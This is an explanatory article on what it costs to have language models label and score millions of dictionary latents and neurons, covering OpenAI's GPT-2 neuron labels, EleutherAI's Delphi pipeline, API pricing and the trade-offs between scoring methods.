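# The cost of automatically labelling and scoring millions of dictionary latents

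## What has to be paid for when a latent is labelled and scored

Automated labelling uses one language model to describe, in a phrase or a sentence, what an internal unit of another language model responds to. Further model calls then test the description. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally, adopted the method because they now want to understand millions of units, and at that number the price of each call matters.

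A language model processes text as tokens, pieces of about four characters in English, and at every layer it turns each token into an activation vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The individual numbers, called neurons, are hard to interpret because most of them respond to texts that have little in common. Researchers therefore train a separate network, called a dictionary, on these vectors to get something easier to interpret. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder converts the vector into a much longer list of latents, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from the nonzero ones. The other common kind, the transcoder, learns to predict the output of one part of the model from that part's input. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses dictionaries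 in which fewer than 60 latents are active on any one token, out of 131,072 in the larger ones for Google's model Gemma 2 9B. The model whose activations go into the dictionary is called the subject model, and many papers call a latent a "feature".

Training gives a latent a direction and an index, but no description of what it represents. Someone has to read the passages where latent 3031 in layer 5 is active to notice that they contain feminine pronouns. The label is a written description of that pattern. Without labels, nobody can search a dictionary for a concept or tell which latent to turn up to steer the subject model.

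Paulo and colleagues had people label 100 latents by hand. But one large dictionary for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B adds up to 5.5 million latents, and labelling them by hand at five minutes each would take about 460,000 hours, or some 230 working years. OpenAI raised the same problem in 2023, when it used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Labels written by hand would not clearly be better, either. On one of Paulo and colleagues' tests, human labels had a median accuracy of 0.75 and labels from the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B had 0.76, where random labels get about 0.5.

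### One latent from start to finish

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind that paper, illustrates its method with a latent that is active on words about returning and going back. The researchers first run a large body of text, here 10 million tokens, through the subject model with the dictionary attached. Their software, Delphi, documented in *Automated Interpretability*, saves the text along with the position and strength of every non-zero activation. This latent was active on "will return to about its" and "were forced to retreat", but not on a passage about frozen pizzas. A single run collects the activations of every latent in the dictionary.

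The second step needs an explainer, the language model that writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and gave it 40 activating examples for each latent. Each example was a 32-token excerpt with double angle brackets around the active tokens and the strength of each activation listed underneath. The explainer's label for this latent described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position".

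A plausible label can still be wrong, so a scorer, usually another language model, tests it on excerpts that the explainer did not have. In detection, the simplest test, the scorer gets the label and five excerpts and has to pick the ones on which the latent is active. In this example, the five included "We needed to go back-to", a phrase about the term "regression" and another about a baritone. The scorer's output was 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, which marks the first two of these as active and the baritone phrase as inactive.

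Bad labels are common enough to justify the expense of scoring. Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected 19 of the first 50 labels that Delphi produced for a dictionary on the small model Gemma 2 2B. One read "short substrings", but the latent responds to tokens ending in the letter u. Their work also gives a reason not to trust the scores too far. They had interpretability experts write labels for 27 latents, with time to experiment on the model, and the scorer got 58% on detection with the experts' labels against 85% with Delphi's. One expert found that a latent anticipates a next word to do with applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. The money spent on scoring therefore buys a check on whether a label helps a model sort excerpts, which a true label may not do well.

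Finally, someone has to host the label, its score and the examples so that people can look them up. EleutherAI released its labels through Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Storage and web serving cost little per latent, but the cost recurs every month the site is up.

### The cost identity

The cost of treating a whole dictionary this way is

total = collection + N × (k × cost of one label + m × cost of scoring one excerpt) + hosting

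where N is the number of latents, k the number of candidate labels that the explainer writes for each, and m the number of excerpts that the scorer judges for each latent, counted over all its candidates. A project that writes five candidates and tests each on 20 excerpts has k = 5 and m = 100.

Only the middle term is proportional to N. Collection depends mainly on the size of the subject model and how much text is run through it, and the same run serves a hundred latents or a hundred thousand. It still depends slightly on N, because a wider dictionary takes more computation and its rarer latents may require more text. Hosting depends partly on N, since every latent adds a record to the database, and partly on traffic and time. Somebody who labels a few hundred latents may therefore pay mostly for collection, but with millions of latents the middle term tends to be the largest cost, unless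 the subject model is very large.

### From tokens to dollars per million latents

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, usually quote prices per million tokens, and charge more for output than for input (the instructions, the excerpts and the label under test). According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, as of December 2026 the company charges $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and $8 and $40 on its top model, Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Output costs five times as much as input on all three.

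Since the prices are per million tokens, the conversion is short. A step that uses 1,000 tokens per latent uses 1,000 million tokens per million latents, so

dollars per million latents = input tokens per latent × input price + output tokens per latent × output price

with both prices in dollars per million tokens.

In July 2024 EleutherAI measured 963 input and 30 output tokens for writing one label, and 778 input and 12 output tokens for one scoring call, which covers five excerpts. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model of the time, cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. A million labels therefore cost 963 × $0.15 + 30 × $0.60, or about $162, and EleutherAI's own table lists $160. On Claude Haiku 5.5 the same labels cost 963 × $0.10 + 30 × $0.50, or about $111. The table below shows the same calculation for the three current models at full list price.

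| Per million latents | Input / output tokens per latent | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 963 / 30 | $111 | $2,230 | $8,900 |
| Scoring 5 excerpts (one call) | 778 / 12 | $84 | $1,680 | $6,700 |
| Scoring 100 excerpts (20 calls) | 15,563 / 240 | $1,680 | $33,500 | $134,000 |
| One label and 100 scored excerpts | 16,526 / 270 | $1,790 | $35,800 | $143,000 |

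When each latent gets one label and is scored on 100 excerpts, scoring accounts for about 94% of the cost. The number of excerpts, m, therefore affects the total far more than the length of the explainer's prompt does, and a price "per million latents" means little unless m is also given.

These token counts are approximate for any other model, because models split text into tokens differently. They also leave out the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If an explainer on Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 300 tokens of reasoning per label, that would add 300 × 0.50 = $150 per million latents, more than the cost of the label itself. When Paulo and colleagues had an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, reason step by step first, median scores hardly changed.

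Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that forms a hypothesis about a latent, runs experiments on the subject model and revises the hypothesis. Running it on Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, or $390,000 to $1.7 million for a million latents. That is roughly 20 to 95 times the cost of generating a plain label and scoring 100 excerpts with the same model, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. On the 27 latents they tested, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% across three tests, and Delphi's averaged 83.8%.

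The conversion can also be used to check published prices. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million latents at $200. But 40 excerpts of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens per latent before any instructions, and the prices in their scoring table imply about $0.34 per million tokens for Llama. At that rate, labelling a million latents would cost more than $430, over twice the stated figure.

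### Discounts, and renting processors instead

Labelling is rarely urgent, so it suits batch processing, where the customer submits a large set of requests and waits for the answers. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% batch discount on both input and output. OpenAI also halves its rates for batch requests to its cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, which in September 2026 had the same list price as Claude Haiku 5.5 has now. Batch processing halves every dollar figure in the table above.

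Prefix caching lowers the cost of repeating the same instructions and worked examples at the start of every scoring prompt. Only the label and the excerpts at the end change. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model has to compute intermediate states for each token it reads. The provider can save those states for the opening of a prompt and reuse them whenever another prompt opens identically. On Claude Haiku 5.5, writing the opening to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price, and reading it in later requests costs a tenth of the input price.

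Paulo and colleagues counted 17,000 input tokens for detection on 100 excerpts, and 11,900 of those tokens could come from a cache. Their prompts were slightly longer than those of July 2024. At Claude Haiku 5.5 prices, detection for a million latents would cost $1,820 without caching and about $750 with it. Anthropic lets customers combine the two discounts, which lowers the cost to about $375.

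Providers cache a prompt's repeated opening only if it meets a minimum length. The opening of each detection prompt is about 595 tokens, which is above the 512 that Anthropic requires for Claude Haiku 5.5 but below the 1,024 that OpenAI requires on its recent models, so OpenAI would bill the whole prompt at the ordinary rate. OpenAI suggests padding the opening. Cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the ordinary price, so 1,024 of them cost as much as 102 ordinary tokens, and over millions of calls it is cheaper to add worked examples until the opening is long enough. The saving is not certain on every call, because a request has to reach a machine that holds the saved states, and some requests go to other machines when traffic is heavy.

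The alternative is to rent graphics processors and run an open-weight model on them. The renter pays by the hour, so the price per token depends on how busy the processor is. An Nvidia H100 rented for $2.82 an hour in November 2026, according to the index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The same money buys 28 million input tokens on Claude Haiku 5.5, so a rented H100 has to average about 7,800 input tokens per second to match the list price, and twice that to match the batch price. Running calls one after another is far too slow. EleutherAI timed a compressed Llama 3 70B on a single A6000, an older and smaller card, at 3.1 seconds per label and 4.3 seconds per scoring call. At that speed, one label and 20 scoring calls for each of a million latents would take 2.8 years. Renters therefore have to use software that processes many requests at once,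 which is much faster.

GPU rents do not reliably fall. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The price of small models, however, has fallen. Claude Haiku 4.5 still cost $1 per million input tokens in October 2026, and its successor costs a tenth of that.

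## OpenAI's labels for every neuron of GPT-2, 2023

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) presented labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. This was the largest effort of its kind at the time, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

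The labelling software works the same way for neurons and dictionary latents because it needs text with a number attached to every token, which both can supply. Later projects could therefore reuse the method almost unchanged. Neuronpedia, a site for browsing latents, has a page called *oai_token-act-pair* that lists OpenAI's default prompts as one way to label a latent, with newer explainers such as GPT-4o added.

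### Writing the label

OpenAI first had to find text on which each neuron is active. It ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL, according to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023). For each neuron, OpenAI then picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. The excerpts total 3.84 million tokens, which a model of this size can process with little compute.

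The explainer, GPT-4, received the five excerpts as a list with one token per line, each followed by a tab and the neuron's activation on that token, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. For a neuron that responds to words about retail, the line for "shops" might end in 9 and the line for "the" in 0. The prompt also contained instructions to describe in one sentence what the neuron responds to, and a few worked examples in the expected style. GPT-4 then completed the phrase "this neuron activates for".

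This layout adds a tab, a number (usually zero) and a line break to every token of text, so Lee and colleagues estimate that it uses four times as many tokens as the text alone. Five excerpts contain 320 tokens of text and take up about 1,280 tokens of the prompt. The average prompt they measured was 2,338 tokens long, which leaves about 1,060 for the instructions and worked examples.

### Scoring by simulation

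To test a label, OpenAI gave it to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, together with excerpts that the explainer had not received. Without access to the neuron's activations, the simulator used the label to predict them for every token, again on a scale from 0 to 10. This scoring method is called simulation.

The simulator is a language model, so it assigns a probability to each possible next token, including the tokens "0" to "10". The predicted activation is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives 60% to 0, 30% to 5 and 10% to 8, the prediction is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.3. This average carries more information than the single most likely number, which would be 0 here and on most other tokens.

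The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

where sᵢ is the simulated activation on token i, aᵢ is the true one, and s̄ and ā are their averages. A score of 1 means that the two series rise and fall together exactly, and a score of 0 means that they are unrelated. Correlation ignores scale, so it does not matter that the simulator works from 0 to 10 while the neuron's own values have a different range.

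Huang and colleagues report that each score uses ten excerpts, five on which the neuron is most active and five chosen at random. Random excerpts alone would be a poor test because a neuron is rarely active, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activations. At 64 tokens per excerpt, one score requires 640 predictions.

Correlation was itself the cheaper option. According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes *Automated Interpretability* (2024), OpenAI's gold standard was ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activation inside the subject model with the simulated one and measures how far the model's output changes. The score is

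1 − (output change with simulated activations) / (output change with the neuron's average activation)

so a label gets 1 if the simulated values leave the output as it was, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. The "output change" is a standard distance between two probability distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the text. Ablation scoring needs the same simulation plus extra runs of the subject model. OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable substitute and mostly used that.

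### One call per token, or one call per excerpt

OpenAI's software can run the simulator in two ways, and the cost differs enormously.

The straightforward way is to ask about one token at a time. Each prompt contains the instructions, the worked examples, the label, the text up to one token and a request for that token's activation. The simulator generates a single token, and the software reads the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 in that position. An excerpt of 64 tokens takes 64 calls with nearly identical prompts. Scoring every neuron in GPT-2 XL this way would take 197 million calls.

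The other way predicts the activations for the whole excerpt in one pass through the simulator. The prompt lists all 64 tokens, one per line, with the word "unknown" where each activation should be. The simulator generates no text and returns only the probabilities it computed while processing the prompt. This works because a language model predicts the next token at every position in its input, even where the input already contains that token. Just before each "unknown", the simulator assigns some probability to "unknown" and some to each number. The software keeps only the numbers, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and takes the average as before.

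For this to work, the simulator has to assign a reasonable probability to a number after a long run of "unknown". OpenAI therefore used worked examples that mark each line "unknown" at first and switch to real activations partway through.

The saving is easy to estimate. If the instructions, worked examples and label take P tokens, then an excerpt of 64 tokens costs

- 64 × P + 2,080 input tokens when the simulator handles one token at a time, since the text in the prompts grows from 1 token to 64
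- P + 256 input tokens when it handles the whole excerpt, since each line takes about four tokens.

Assuming P is 1,000, the two forms take 66,080 and 1,256 tokens per excerpt, a difference of about 53 times. Even with the smaller form, ten excerpts would take about 12,600 tokens, more than five times the average explainer prompt used to write a label.

The cheaper form also requires the provider to return probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which many commercial interfaces do not do. When Lee and colleagues did their work in 2023, GPT-4's public interface returned no token probabilities at all, so they could not use GPT-4 as the simulator in either form. They instead used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a less capable model that OpenAI had just released. One reason to run an open-weight model on rented processors is that the user can read all of its probabilities.

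OpenAI later added a version that needs no probabilities. The simulator copies the excerpt token by token, writing a predicted activation next to each one. The copy is billed as output, which costs five times as much as input on the current models priced earlier. The software allows up to 2,000 output tokens per excerpt, so a label tested on ten excerpts could use 20,000. At Claude Haiku 5.5's output price of $0.50 per million tokens, that is one cent per label, or $10,000 per million labels, before any input. Each prediction is also a single number instead of an average, and if the simulator miscopies the excerpt, the software records a prediction of zero for every token.

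### What the labels cost and how good they were

OpenAI described the whole procedure as "quite compute intensive". It ran its own models, but Lee and colleagues' expenses suggest what an outside customer would have paid. In 2023 they spent about $200 per 1,000 neurons to have GPT-4 write labels with five different prompts. OpenAI's prompt accounted for about 36% of the tokens, or $71 per 1,000 neurons. At that rate, labelling GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would have cost about $22,000, excluding scoring. EleutherAI later estimated the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents, or roughly $41,000 for 307,200.

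OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of the labels scored badly and that just over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8, the level at which it considered a label to explain most of a neuron's strongest activations. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons at that level in the published data, or 0.6% of the total. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. The best labels cluster in the first few layers, and OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting".

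If the count of 1,700 is right, OpenAI labelled and scored about 180 neurons for each label that reached a score of 0.8. At EleutherAI's cost estimate, that is around $24 per good label. The price of a single call is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't also know the share of usable labels.

The explainer was part of the problem, since human-written labels scored higher than GPT-4's, and labels from more capable explainers scored higher than those from weaker ones. Scores also rose when OpenAI had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise the label using the neuron's activations on them, though this requires extra model calls for every neuron.

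The choice of neurons as the unit seems to have mattered more. OpenAI also looked for directions in layer 10, meaning weighted combinations of its neurons, that would be easier to label. The software started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, and adjusted the direction to match the simulation better. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.718 for the directions it found, higher than about 98.5% of the individual neurons. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the procedure selected the directions for their scores. Repeating the labelling and simulation at every step would also be far too expensive for millions of units. Still, the result suggested that combinations of neurons could be much easier to describe than individual neurons, and a dictionary finds such combinations without calling an explainer.

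OpenAI made the activations, labels, scores and simulated values for each neuron available through its code repository. In August 2023 it added a warning that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of one mathematical function, so the activations behind the labels were a little wrong. For GPT-2 Small, a smaller model that it had also labelled, the median error was 0.009 and one value in a hundred was off by more than 0.08. The effect on the labels was probably small. A larger error in collecting the activations would be costly, because it would affect every label and score that follows, and correcting it would mean paying for all of them again.

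### Cheaper prompts

Lee and colleagues asked whether the explainer needs a number on every token. They wrote four shorter prompts that show each excerpt as ordinary text:

- Summary gives the text and then a list of the tokens with the highest activations.
- Highlight puts square brackets around those tokens in the text.
- Highlight Summary does both.
- The longest of the four also gives the activation values of those tokens, so it omits little except the zeros.

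They tested the prompts with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 as explainers. The simulation scores in the table are averages over randomly chosen neurons. Five of the authors rated the labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

| Prompt | Tokens | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | Human rating, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 2,338 | 0.096 / 0.121 | 3.49 / 4.37 |
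| Summary | 959 | 0.125 / 0.124 | 4.31 / 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 / 0.124 | 4.05 / 4.27 |
| Highlight Summary | 1,032 | 0.124 / 0.119 | 4.20 / 4.35 |
| Highlight Summary with values | 1,360 | 0.109 / 0.122 | 3.84 / 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5, every shorter prompt produced better labels than the original. With GPT-4, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The numbers in the original prompt apparently make a weak explainer's labels worse, while a stronger explainer can handle them but doesn't benefit from them. With either model, the Summary prompt produces adequate labels with 59% fewer tokens. EleutherAI's later prompts, which put angle brackets around the active tokens, follow the same idea.

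The saving from a shorter explainer prompt depends on the explainer. With GPT-4 at 2023 prices, the Summary prompt would have cost about $29 per 1,000 neurons instead of $71, which would have saved nearly $13,000 over all of GPT-2 XL. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the saving was about 50 cents per 1,000 neurons, while simulation cost $16 per 1,000 labels. Shortening the prompt therefore barely reduces the total cost of a project that uses a cheap explainer and scores everything by simulation.

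For its larger comparisons, the team replaced simulation with a small embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts get similar vectors. The team used it to measure how close each new label was to the one OpenAI had published. This cost $0.02 per 1,000 neurons for all five prompts, compared with $80 for simulation. OpenAI's labels were often wrong, so the team mostly used neurons with high scores. The method is useful for choosing a prompt before a large run, but it cannot score a new dictionary because it needs good existing labels to compare against.

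### High scores and wrong labels

Huang and colleagues tested how accurate high-scoring labels are. They picked 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8, and treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that fits the description and on no other text.

They checked the two halves of the claim separately. To find text that fits the label but leaves the neuron inactive, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each one into a sentence. To find the opposite error, they searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covers them. They then reviewed the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the rest.

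On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the text that fitted its label, and 50% of the text that activated it fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Labels paired with random neurons were almost entirely wrong, so OpenAI's labels do contain information, but they are much less accurate than a score of 0.8 or more suggests.

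Within this group, higher-scoring labels were not more accurate, with a correlation of −0.1 between score and accuracy. However, all 300 labels came from the narrow range between 0.8 and 1, and the score might still separate these from the many labels near 0.1. OpenAI had also claimed less than Huang and colleagues tested, because its threshold concerned only a neuron's strongest activations.

The choice of excerpts explains much of the gap. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. The five top excerpts will not reveal this, because the software picked them for containing "2000". The error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a share p of all excerpts does, the chance of that is

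1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of 1,000, the wrong label gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, provided that the simulator correctly predicts the activations the label implies.

The scorer would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of including "2001" at least once, so neither a better simulator nor a moderately larger number of excerpts would help. Simulating 3,000 excerpts for every label is impractical, but asking a model for 20 phrases that fit the label takes only a short call, and about half of them would contain "2001". Someone with a fixed scoring budget would do better to spend part of it on excerpts chosen to expose a wrong label than to spend all of it on random ones.

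Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses these neurons as their labels imply. If some neurons represent locations, for example, then replacing their activations on "The capital of Canada is" with their activations on the same sentence about France should change the model's answer from Ottawa to Paris. The team ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover 27% of OpenAI's labels. On most tasks, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by their labels and scores changed the answer about as often as replacing those of neurons chosen at random. Only neurons with labels about numbers changed it more often.

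Some of this failure is due to the neurons and not the labels, since the team found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. But a much simpler method of choosing neurons worked far better. It picked neurons that were highly active on the relevant words and less active on other words. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect on the model's answers. The method requires the activations and a list of relevant words, but no calls to an explainer or a simulator.

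## EleutherAI's open pipeline and its cheaper scoring, 2024 to 2025

In simulation, the scorer must predict a number for every token of every excerpt. EleutherAI wanted to test labels on many more excerpts than it could afford to simulate, so it switched to tests in which the scorer gives one yes-or-no answer per excerpt. It published a first version in a blog post in July 2024, and Paulo and colleagues presented a fuller one at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025. The software is free to use and is now the Delphi library.

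Yes-or-no answers suit latents because a latent is zero on nearly all text, so a scorer mainly needs to predict whether it is active. Paulo and colleagues argue that a predictor that outputs only zero or the latent's average non-zero activation could capture most of the variation.

### Which choices improve a label

Paulo and colleagues tested variations of their standard setup, in which Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 excerpts to label each latent, on about 500 latents. They scored each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts. The table shows the median accuracy on fuzzing and detection, the two tests explained in the next part. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

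| Setup | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 excerpts | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 excerpts | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 40 excerpts | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 60 excerpts | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Only the most strongly activating excerpts | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random activating excerpts | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Excerpts from every band of activation strength | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B as explainer | 0.76 | 0.74 |
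| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |

OpenAI had shown GPT-4 only the excerpts with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that this makes labels too narrow. For example, one latent is active on "buffer", "buff" and the name "Buffy". When the explainer was given only the top excerpts, it wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.74 on detection. When it was given excerpts from the whole range of activations, its label included the other words and scored 0.93.

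A wider range of excerpts can also make the explainer's label worse. For a latent that responds to descriptions of food, the wider range produced a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, with a detection score of 0.54. The top excerpts alone led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. On average the wider range scores two or three points higher, but the test gives it an advantage because the scoring excerpts also come from the whole range.

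Going from 10 excerpts to 40 adds only 960 tokens per latent. The paper's cost table implies a Llama price of $0.34 per million tokens, so the extra excerpts cost about $330 per million latents. The larger Llama model did clearly better than the smaller one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about nine times as much per input token as the larger Llama and did no better, although Paulo and colleagues had not tuned their prompts for it.

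Human labels scored the same as Llama's on fuzzing and detection but higher on simulation, with a median of 0.36 against Llama's 0.29. The two cheaper tests may therefore fail to measure some of what makes a human label better.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the test described earlier, the scorer marks each of five excerpts 1 or 0. The activating excerpts come in equal numbers from ten bands of activation strength, so a label that fits only the strongest activations loses points. In 2024 EleutherAI used 50 activating excerpts and 20 random non-activating ones for each latent. With that mix, a scorer that always answered 1 would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating excerpts marked 1 and the share of non-activating excerpts marked 0. A scorer that always answers 1 gets 50% on this measure.

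Fuzzing uses the same format, but each excerpt has some tokens in double angle brackets, and the scorer decides whether those tokens fit the label. For a label about positions in American football, brackets around "tight end" are right and brackets around "about" are wrong. In the 2024 version, the software made the wrong examples by bracketing random inactive tokens in activating excerpts. EleutherAI reported at the time that the scorer failed badly at spotting them.

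The two tests can give the same label very different scores. One latent's label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a bracketed "is needed" fits that description, but only 0.43 on detection, because it does not narrow down which of the many sentences with such verbs activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

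Both tests use few tokens per excerpt, mainly because five excerpts share one prompt. A detection prompt takes about 850 tokens, of which 595 are instructions and worked examples, for an average of 170 tokens per excerpt. The cheaper form of simulation, which handles a whole excerpt in one pass, needs a separate prompt for every excerpt and uses 1,049 tokens each time, about 875 of them repeated from prompt to prompt. Putting ten excerpts in each detection prompt would lower the average to about 110 tokens per excerpt, though a longer list might make the scorer less accurate.

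### Surprisal and embedding scoring

Surprisal scoring asks whether the label makes an excerpt easier to predict. The scorer M is a base model, meaning one without the later training that turns it into a chatbot. It computes the probability of the excerpt x twice, once after reading the label z and once after reading a fixed dummy label z₀, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is

v(x) = log p_M(x | z) − log p_M(x | z₀)

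where the logarithm of an excerpt's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. Suppose an excerpt about banks has a log-probability of −80 after a label about banking and −86 after the dummy label. Then v is 6, so the label helped. For an excerpt about gardening, the two values might be −90 and −89, which gives −1.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating excerpt has a higher v than a randomly chosen non-activating one. A useless label gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The scorer generates no text, but it has to process every excerpt twice and return the probabilities of the tokens in its prompt. Surprisal scoring therefore has the same practical limitation as the cheaper form of simulation. The dummy half of the calculation does not depend on the label, so it needs to run only once when several labels are compared on the same excerpts.

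Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A small embedding model converts the label and every excerpt into vectors, and the software measures how closely the direction of each excerpt's vector matches that of the label's. The score is again an AUROC, with this similarity in place of v. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that a 7-billion-parameter model did not score significantly better.

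The method uses about 40 tokens per excerpt, little more than the excerpt itself, because there are no worked examples to repeat. The excerpt vectors are reusable, so scoring a second label for the same latent requires processing only that label's tokens. However, the model compares whole passages, which is a weakness. For example, one latent is active on "plus" and similar connecting words, and its label mentions conjunctions and addition. The label scored 0.73 under simulation but only 0.43 with embeddings, since a sentence about installation costs that contains "plus" is not mainly about conjunctions.

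### Intervention scoring

Intervention scoring is meant for latents that have a clear effect on the subject model's output but no clear pattern in the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was just 0.6.

The label for this test comes from the latent's effects. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, receives ten prompts along with the tokens whose probability rises most when the software turns the latent up. If those tokens are "4", "10" and "one", the label might be "numbers".

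Scoring then uses 30 other prompts, each of which stops at the first token on which the latent is active. The subject model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent turned up. A scorer, here the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, reads each passage and computes how probable the label is as a description of what the passage has too much of. The score is the average increase in that log-probability:

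S = E_x [ E_{i∼G_I(x)} log p_M(z | i) − E_{g∼G(x)} log p_M(z | g) ]

Here x is a prompt, z is the label, E is an average, G(x) is the distribution of normal continuations and G_I(x) is their distribution under the intervention. In practice the team generated one continuation of each kind per prompt.

A very strong intervention can force the subject model to write the same thing every time, which is easy to describe but reveals little. The team therefore compared interventions only at equal strength, defined as

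σ = E_x [ D_KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_I(· | x) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how much the next-token probabilities with the intervention, p_I, differ from the normal ones, p. For each latent, a binary search adjusts the intervention until σ is within 10% of the target.

Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, which suggests that some "bad" latents only need a different kind of label. Latents from a real dictionary also scored higher than those from a random one.

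Paulo and colleagues give no price for intervention scoring. The other tests reuse activations from a single collection run, but this one runs the subject model again for every latent, on up to 30 × 2 × 72 = 4,320 tokens before the binary search. For a million latents, that is up to 4.3 billion tokens, about 430 times the 10 million in the collection run. Intervention scoring therefore makes more sense as a second test for latents that fail the first one than as a test for a whole dictionary.

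### What each test costs and how well it matches human judgment

The next table gives the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each, at the prices in the 2025 paper. The last column shows how well each test agreed with human ratings, measured by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical. Simulation has only one agreement figure, so it appears twice.

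| Test | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Simulation, whole excerpt at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 | 0.60 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 | 0.60 |
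| Embedding | 4,000 | none | about $50 with an embedding model | – | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | no figure | no figure | no figure | – | 0.34 |

Fuzzing on Llama costs about a fifth as much as the cheaper form of simulation and a twenty-eighth as much as the token-by-token form. Paulo and colleagues think the real difference is larger, because Claude and Llama give similar scores on fuzzing and detection, but Claude is the better simulator. It might be fairer to compare fuzzing on Llama, at $676, with simulation on Claude, which costs 47 times as much at $31,500.

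People read 81 labels next to about 700 excerpts and rated how well each label matched the text on a scale from 1 to 4. With so few labels, the ranking at the top is uncertain. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing's 0.69 and about 0.43 to 0.72 for detection's 0.59. Fuzzing may also have had an advantage because the highest rating was for labels that describe the activation of the tokens, which is close to what fuzzing tests. Still, the data suggest that both cheap tests match human judgment about as well as simulation does.

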